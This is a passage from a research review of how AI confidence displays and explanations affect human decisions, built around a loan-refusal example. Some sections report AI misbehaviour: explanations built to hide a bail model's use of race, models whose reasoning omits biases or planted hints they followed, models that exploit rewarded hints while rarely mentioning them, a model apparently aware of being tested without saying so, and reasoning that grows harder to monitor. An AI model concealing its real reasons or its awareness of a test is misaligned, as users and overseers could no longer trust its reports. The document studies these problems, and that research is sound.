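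In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations for the other 179 participants. The model's answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants believed the answers more when the wording was more confident, which is sensible if the wording is accurate. They also believed answers with longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

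Steyvers and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the estimates from the second experiment where the two happened to match, such as when a participant saw low-confidence wording with a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

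However, participants' decisions did not improve. The researchers could test this only on the multiple-choice questions, which participants also answered themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, people had learned when to doubt the system but lacked the knowledge to correct it. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not reliably better at judging the model's answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

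Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases in a simulated trivia task. When an answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% relied on it, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which are close to synonyms.

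It may also matter whether the model presents the doubt as its own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Relying less on wrong answers is an improvement, but whether a hedge helps overall also depends on how many right answers it leads people to reject.

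### What "very likely" and "85%" mean

Verbal confidence works only if readers attach roughly the right probability to the words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies into a table of the probabilities people attach to 115 expressions. They then had GPT-4o use such expressions while answering science questions, and calculated the probability for each expression that best fitted the model's record of right and wrong answers.

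| Expression | Probability for people | Probability fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |

By this estimate, a reader should have trusted GPT-4o more when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely", although people rank the two phrases in the opposite order. The fitted values reflect the model's record on one set of questions, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the values for rare expressions are unstable. The fitted probability for plain "likely" was exactly zero, which is implausible for the word in general.

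Even so, the mismatch could mislead people. When Duan and colleagues used the human probabilities to score GPT-4o's wording on a set of school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, which is worse than chance. Someone who read the words in the ordinary way would have tended to trust the wrong answers more than the right ones. Values fitted to the model raised the AUC to about 0.6. But the human probabilities did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set that the researchers tried, so ordinary readings are usually somewhat informative.

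Numbers are less vague than words, but people disagree about what they measure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85%" confidence. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A user who thinks the system has already checked an answer may not check it herself, even when the figure is perfectly calibrated.

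### Confidence for each part of an answer

A long answer may contain both solid and doubtful claims, and a single confidence score doesn't show which are which. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a small version of GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or a heat map that coloured each word by its uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

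The heat map made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% for the group that saw no scores. Agreement was about six points higher both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the heat map did not make people better at telling the two apart. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers.

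The reasoning diagram also reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess the answers without outside sources. But accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups. It was 65.7% without scores, 64.8% with the heat map, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with a single score.

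Lack of outside knowledge cannot fully explain this result. Participants without scores were right well over half the time although only half the model's answers were right, so they could correct at least some of its mistakes. A good score should have helped them find those mistakes. But the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reflect current methods, whose estimates are often overconfident. Each display also used a different method to calculate uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to realistic displays, but it does not show which level of detail would be best if the figures were accurate.

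In an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

Users may need help acting on uncertainty as well as seeing it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out questionable passages in a long answer, ranks them by priority, and gives the user context and options for dealing with each one. In a task where 18 participants had limited capacity to check an answer, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with the tool than with a display that showed only confidence cues. The study was small and had no group without cues, so it doesn't show whether confidence cues alone are better than none.

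### When the stated confidence is wrong

Small errors in stated confidence may make little difference to users. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying how well calibrated forecasts were. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay. Participants learned the outcome after each of 20 cases.

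Calibrating the forecasts cut their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People trusted the calibrated forecasts no more than the original ones, and their actions followed both about equally closely. This is unsurprising, since 20 cases are too few for anyone to notice an average error of nine percentage points or less. Participants did notice when the outcomes were random, and they gave those forecasts the lowest trust ratings.

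Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A stated probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value the researchers used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The correction compensates by displaying more extreme numbers, so a forecast of 79% appears as slightly more than 90%.

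With this correction, people's actions followed the calibrated forecasts significantly more closely in both experiments, but their reported trust did not change. The paper does not report whether their decisions were better. The correction also works by displaying a number that is no longer calibrated, so a loan officer who reads a displayed 90% as a literal frequency will be misinformed.

Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system overstated its confidence. The exaggeration may have helped because people would otherwise have ignored too much good advice. But the extra trust is unwarranted, because it comes from the exaggeration. Overstating confidence would do harm if the system were less accurate than the person using it.

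Large errors in individual cases are more dangerous. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI system was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose its eight mistakes so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. They compared participants who saw the confidence figures with others who saw only the AI's predictions.

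When the AI gave a wrong prediction with high confidence, seeing its confidence figure multiplied the odds that a participant would follow it by about 2.8, compared with about 0.6 when its confidence was low. A participant who would otherwise have followed the wrong prediction 70% of the time would follow it about 87% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the figures had no significant effect on overreliance overall. Participants followed the confident mistakes even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

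In this experiment, the AI stated low confidence in half of its wrong answers, which gave users a useful warning. Real systems may do no better, since confident errors were also common in Sánchez's audit of AI agents. If so, showing users the stated confidence could lead them to rely more on the wrong answers that are hardest to spot.

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on a much larger sample, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most also saw a label indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62 on average. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers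 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer differed between the types of indicator and depended mainly on whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell somewhat more after high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer cautious confidence indicators. The study measured only attitudes, and participants had no decision to make.

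### Where decisions improved

Behzad and colleagues report the clearest sign of a gain in accuracy. Participants without AI were right in 78.0% of cases, and those who saw only the AI's predictions were right in 79.0%. Accuracy rose to 82.5% when each prediction came with a confidence figure, higher than the AI's own 80%. Participants who were shown how often the AI had been right about similar people reached 81.5%. Those who were told that the AI was 80% accurate reached 79.6%, perhaps because an overall figure doesn't show which predictions to doubt.

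The evidence for this gain is weak. Behzad and colleagues tested the scores for significance only against the group without AI, which they had recruited separately. A fairer comparison is with people who saw only the AI's predictions, and they scored 3.5 percentage points lower, a difference of between one and two correct answers out of 40. The result does fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their own null result, because people in the later experiment were almost as accurate as the AI and so probably had more to contribute when it was unsure.

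| Experiment | Users and task | What the confidence information changed | Were decisions more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Laypeople predicting incomes | People followed confident predictions more | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Laypeople judging a chatbot's answers | Belief matched correctness better when wording matched confidence | No, on multiple-choice questions |
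| Villavicencio and colleagues | Graduates without medical jobs answering medical questions | Agreement, checking or self-confidence, depending on the display | No |
| Warren and colleagues | Regular AI users rating one chatbot answer | Small changes in belief | Not measured |
| Behzad and colleagues | Laypeople predicting incomes | People followed right answers and confident mistakes more | Probably, by a few points |

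This evidence best supports showing a numerical confidence score for each prediction when the task is a simple yes-or-no judgement and the user is about as good at it as the system. Kim and colleagues found that hedged wording can reduce reliance on wrong answers. For long answers, none of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested improved decisions.

Nearly all the participants were laypeople, so the results provide little evidence about doctors, analysts and other experts, who are the users most likely to have relevant knowledge that the system lacks. The results also provide no evidence about the people affected by the decisions. Nizri and colleagues asked their participants to imagine being the loan officer rather than the applicant.

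## Do explanations show how the system reached its output?

A confidence figure can warn a loan officer that a score is doubtful, but it gives her nothing to check. An explanation might help her check the score if it shows what produced it, but many explanations don't show this. Some come from separate software that approximates the system from outside, and others are text the system writes about itself. Researchers have found or built examples of both kinds that omit factors behind the result.

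### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 50. The average applicant scores 65. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $20,000 and scores 45, so the bank refuses her. The loan officer might see any of these explanations:

| Kind of explanation | What the officer sees | What it claims about the system |
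|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Debt: −11.5 points. Income: −8.5 points. | How far each input moved the score |
| Counterfactual | With $5,000 less debt, she would have scored 50. | How the score would change if an input changed |
| Similar past cases | Three borrowers with similar finances, all of whom defaulted | That the system treats her like them, or only that such cases exist |
| Cited sources | Links to her credit report and the bank's lending policy | That these documents support the refusal |
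| Written reasoning | A paragraph weighing her debt against her income | That these steps led to the refusal |

LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for calculating feature weights. Both can work by feeding the model inputs and recording its outputs, without looking inside it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many variations of the application, such as ones with a slightly higher income or slightly lower debts, and collects the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the variations closest to the real application. The formula might show that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers this applicant's score by about one point. The formula describes the model only for applications similar to hers, and it can change with the way LIME generates the variations.

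SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the model scores a person using only her income and debt, and gives her 45. Someone who knew neither would expect the average score, 65. Knowing only her income would lower the expected score to 60, and knowing only her debt would lower it to 57. Income therefore lowers the expected score by 5 points if it is considered first and by 12 if it is considered after debt, and SHAP assigns it the average, 8.5. Debt lowers it by 8 or 15 points, which averages 11.5. Together, the two averages account for the full 20 points between her score and the average score.

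With $n$ inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[v\bigl(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(B_\pi(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the weight of input $i$, $\pi$ is an order, $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score you would expect if you knew only the inputs in $S$. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software often estimates the average from a sample of them.

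Past cases and citations may reveal nothing about how the model works. Some systems do decide by comparing a loan applicant with earlier ones, but software can also look up similar borrowers after a different kind of model has made the decision. A model can also cite a document without following it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents they were inclined to override. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its written reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning most often gave no sign of it. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases.

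### Testing an explanation by changing the input

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that methods such as LIME can't be completely faithful to a complex model. If a simple approximation captured everything the model computes, the model would be simple too, and nobody would need an explanation. A partial explanation can still be true. If a loan officer is told that an applicant's debt lowered her score, that may be correct even though it leaves out most of the calculation. The officer needs to know whether the stated factors affected the score and whether the explanation omits any that had a large effect.

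The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so researchers test the predictions that follow from an explanation. For example, if the explanation for a rejected application is that the applicant had too much debt, the model should approve the same application with less debt. If changing only the postcode also changes the decision, an explanation that didn't mention the postcode was incomplete.

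Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which has no effect on what the program does.

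A tester needs one experiment to check a factor that an explanation mentions, but finding a factor that the explanation omits is harder because the tester has to guess what to change.

### Explanations that conceal the reason

An explanation can predict a model's decisions perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant from one district and approves all the others. If the applicants from that district all earn less than $45,000 and the others all earn more, the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than $45,000" matches every decision, even though the model doesn't use income.

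Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, call the share of decisions that an explanation reproduces its fidelity, and prove that perfect fidelity doesn't prevent an explanation from being misleading. They also work out when somebody can construct a misleading explanation that users will accept. Let $L$ be the error of the best honest explanation, meaning how often it disagrees with the model. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the error of the best substitute model that avoids forbidden inputs such as race, and $\epsilon_A$ the extra error from keeping those inputs out of the explanation as well. If users tolerate an error of up to $\epsilon_+$, a misleading explanation exists whenever

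$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

With errors of 4%, 3% and 1%, for example, the left side of the condition is 11%, so users who accept an explanation that is wrong 15% of the time could be fooled. The condition is easiest to meet when other inputs reveal a person's race almost as well as stating it would.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built such an explanation for a model that recommends whether to release defendants on bail. The model used race and gender, and it consisted of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to experts in law and criminal justice and check that the experts distrusted it. For the explanation, the researchers searched for rules that matched the model's decisions, left out race and gender, and included factors that experts want to see, such as whether a defendant had previously failed to appear in court. Experts were 9.8 times more likely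 to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules.

The researchers set out to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people. But an honest developer who selects explanations for fidelity alone could make the same kind of error by accident, because an explanation can have high fidelity even if it cites an input that is only correlated with the one the model used.

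A language model's explanation can leave out a factor that affected its decision, even if no one designed the model to do this. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications and write out their reasoning. For each factor under test, another model wrote two versions of every application that were meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision changed, tested whether the changes favoured one version over the other, and checked whether the reasoning cited the factor as a justification.

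In one pair, the applications had identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern for the rejected application but was outweighed by creditworthiness for the approved one. Across all the applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with strong English by 4.8 points and formally worded applications by 4.4. Five of the models favoured women by between 1.5 and 2.8 points. In each case, the models mostly did not cite the factor.

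These average effects are small, and most decisions did not depend on them. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors. To test their method, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases and hide them, and the method detected 85% of those biases.

A model's explanation may mention a factor without disclosing its effect on the output. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned loan applicants' demographics but dismissed them as irrelevant. The researchers counted these dismissals as mentions, so a model could pass this check while denying a real influence.

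### Planted hints

Another way to test written reasoning is to introduce a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), both models then often chose option A and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

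Later models write long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't reliably show what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded using the hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

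*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models whose developers have published their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The models changed their answer to the one the hint suggested in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

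The rates depended on the hint and on how Young measured acknowledgement. A second method searched for keywords, then used three other models to judge the cases with no keywords.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
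| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

No single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is, because results vary with the test and the scoring method. The keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The search counted any matching reference to the opinion, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is partly because the hints in the newer test were more explicit.

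A user who reads only the final answer may also miss what a researcher can see in the model's reasoning. Using keywords alone, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test itself is flawed because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a sound argument for it. That argument would then have helped produce the answer, although an explanation that left out the professor's opinion would still be incomplete. This defence is less convincing when the hinted answer is wrong, as it always was in Young's test, but a bad argument can also help produce a model's answer.

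*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning texts in which changes to the prompt led a model to opposite answers to the same question. The texts in these pairs were 96% as similar to each other as texts in pairs that led to the same answer, and often only the conclusion differed. Reasoning that barely changes can't do much to explain why the answer changed. GPT-4o was an exception, because its reasoning did change with its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models whose reasoning stayed much the same.

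Asking a model to explain its choices afterwards has different limits. In the test with handwritten exam answers, Lee told each model the writers' true ages and asked what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident of the six models, attributed its choices to its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Those explanations may well be right, but the model gave them only after learning the correct answers.

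### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers could try to read its reasons from its internal activity, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. This work has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. The update also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

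OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better initial training and some changes to a model's design improve its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

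Researchers can read a language model's internal activity by translating it into ordinary language. At each step, the model represents its state as a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. The better the rebuilt list matches the original, the more information the description must contain. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They corroborated findings of this kind with other methods.

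The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones. A description of what a model is representing also may not show which part of the representation caused the output. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two others that read internal activity. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a smaller model's conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the smaller model's behaviour. Access to the methods did not improve Opus's predictions. When a change altered the behaviour, the methods' outputs usually described both the altered feature and the behaviour, but the translation method's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of methods have helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may work better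 for some purposes than for explaining ordinary outputs.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team already uses text translations of internal activity in monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. Others are more optimistic about detailed understanding. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Even if that is right, someone would still have to work out which of many neurons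 led to one loan refusal and explain this in terms the officer could use.

### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a decision-maker if it lets her verify the answer. On this view, the explanation needn't describe how the system found the answer. If a model solves an equation and gives the answer 7, a student can check it by substituting 7 into the equation, even if the model's written steps had nothing to do with how it got there. Afroogh and colleagues likewise want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on explanations of complex models.

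This argument holds when the user can check the answer against something independent of the system, the check settles whether the answer is right, and only correctness matters. A sum or a quotation from a linked document can meet all three conditions. But the explanation has to point to the right check. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that in multi-step mathematics, models often make a mistake in their written steps, correct it without saying so, and still reach the right answer. A student who checks only the steps would reject that answer.

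The loan refusal does not meet these conditions. The officer can confirm from the credit report that the applicant owes $20,000, but no document can show whether she would have repaid the loan. The reason for the refusal also matters in itself, and she could find the stated reason convincing even if it is not the real one. If the model's output depended on her religion, an accurate figure for her debt makes an unfair decision look sound, and paying off $5,000 might not get her the loan.

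Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully reflect how the model works. A bank that finds religion cited as grounds for a refusal has good reason to investigate, but it can't conclude that religion had no effect just because the reasoning never mentions it.

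## Do explanations help users tell right outputs from wrong ones?

In experiments, explanations tend to make people trust an AI system more, but on average they barely improve the decisions people make with it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a system scored a loan application may not help a loan officer notice that the score is wrong. The most promising results come from tasks where users could check the explanation against material in front of them.

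### The average effect is small

A pooled analysis of 90 studies found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. We can't tell from this whether the extra trust is warranted, because a reassuring explanation of a bad system would also raise trust. To find out, researchers need to test whether explanations lead people to the right answers on tasks where the answers are known.

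Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of this kind from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between fixed options, and separate groups received different kinds of help. The studies used different tests, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation $s$ of individual scores:

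$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

People who saw an AI's output with an explanation did much better than people who had no AI, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52. They did only slightly better than people who saw the output alone (SMD 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the AI's answers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the gain would be about six points over having no AI and about one point over seeing the output alone.

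Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations. Haag rated that risk with a standard checklist, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned participants to groups at random and whether they reported results selectively.

| Risk of bias | Gain over the AI's output alone (SMD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
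| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | below 0.01 |

The pooled gain of 0.28 is imprecise because it depends heavily on the four of the 33 studies that had a high risk of bias. Without them, it falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature weights had an SMD of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more, and the variation in results offers some support for this. Removing five unusual estimates out of 68 left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, but cut the share of variation that chance can't explain from 50% to 15%. Most experiments found a small effect, while a few setups produced quite different results.

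The meta-analysis doesn't cover how explanations affect decision time or learning. Some of the comparison groups also saw a confidence score with the AI's output, which may have left less for explanations to add.

### Why better scores can still mislead

As in the earlier example of 100 cases, accuracy can rise simply because people follow a good system more. The size of the gain depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. If users accept a share $r$ of its right outputs and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

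$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose an explanation makes people accept five percentage points more of the right outputs and five points more of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change. A gain as small as the one Haag found could come entirely from people following the AI more.

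In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues removed this advantage by making the AI wrong half the time. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. About half also saw a chart of SHAP weights for the facts about the car. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs to produce errors that people should have been able to notice.

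Over the 12 cases, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times, so following the AI left them with slightly fewer right answers overall. Participants who felt they could see how the AI worked followed its advice more, and this association was almost equally strong for right advice (0.174) and wrong advice (0.173).

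The researchers used a statistical model to split the overall association between perceived transparency and being misled by wrong advice (0.173) into three parts. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent were misled less (−0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with being misled more, with competence contributing 0.211 and responsibility 0.217.

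This is a plausible account of how an explanation could backfire, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so people may have described the AI as competent because they had already followed it. The explanations had little visible effect on behaviour. The correlation between seeing an explanation and being misled was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

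### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how it changes the effort of checking. Suppose a user earns $1 for each right answer, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a careful check corrects half of its errors. Checking an output is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 = 10 cents on average. If the user would rather lose 15 cents than make the effort, it is sensible to accept every output without checking.

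More generally, checking pays when

$$e \times d \times b > k$$

where $e$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check corrects the error, $b$ is what a correction is worth to the user, and $k$ is the cost of checking. An explanation that points to the right line of a document might reduce the cost from 15 cents to 5, and then checking pays. But a reassuring explanation can also make errors seem rarer. A user who comes to believe that the AI is wrong only 4% of the time will value a check at 2 cents and skip it even at the lower cost. Someone who holds the AI responsible for the outcome also sees less to gain from correcting it.

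If this is right, explanations should help most when readers can easily check each step. Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fit that prediction. Two used visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. In one, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale from a language model or a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced an image-reasoning model.

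| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and the explanation may not account for all of it, because the study had no comparison group that simply got more time to reconsider. But a survey of confidence alone would have made the explanation look like a success.

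The other puzzle experiment split 100 people into five groups and used items chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% right. The groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without additional information, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them. People who read written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the model's probability for each option, although this difference could be due to chance.

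Even the people who saw probabilities made limited use of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They worked this out after the experiment, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

Results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks candidates to reason about short written arguments. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

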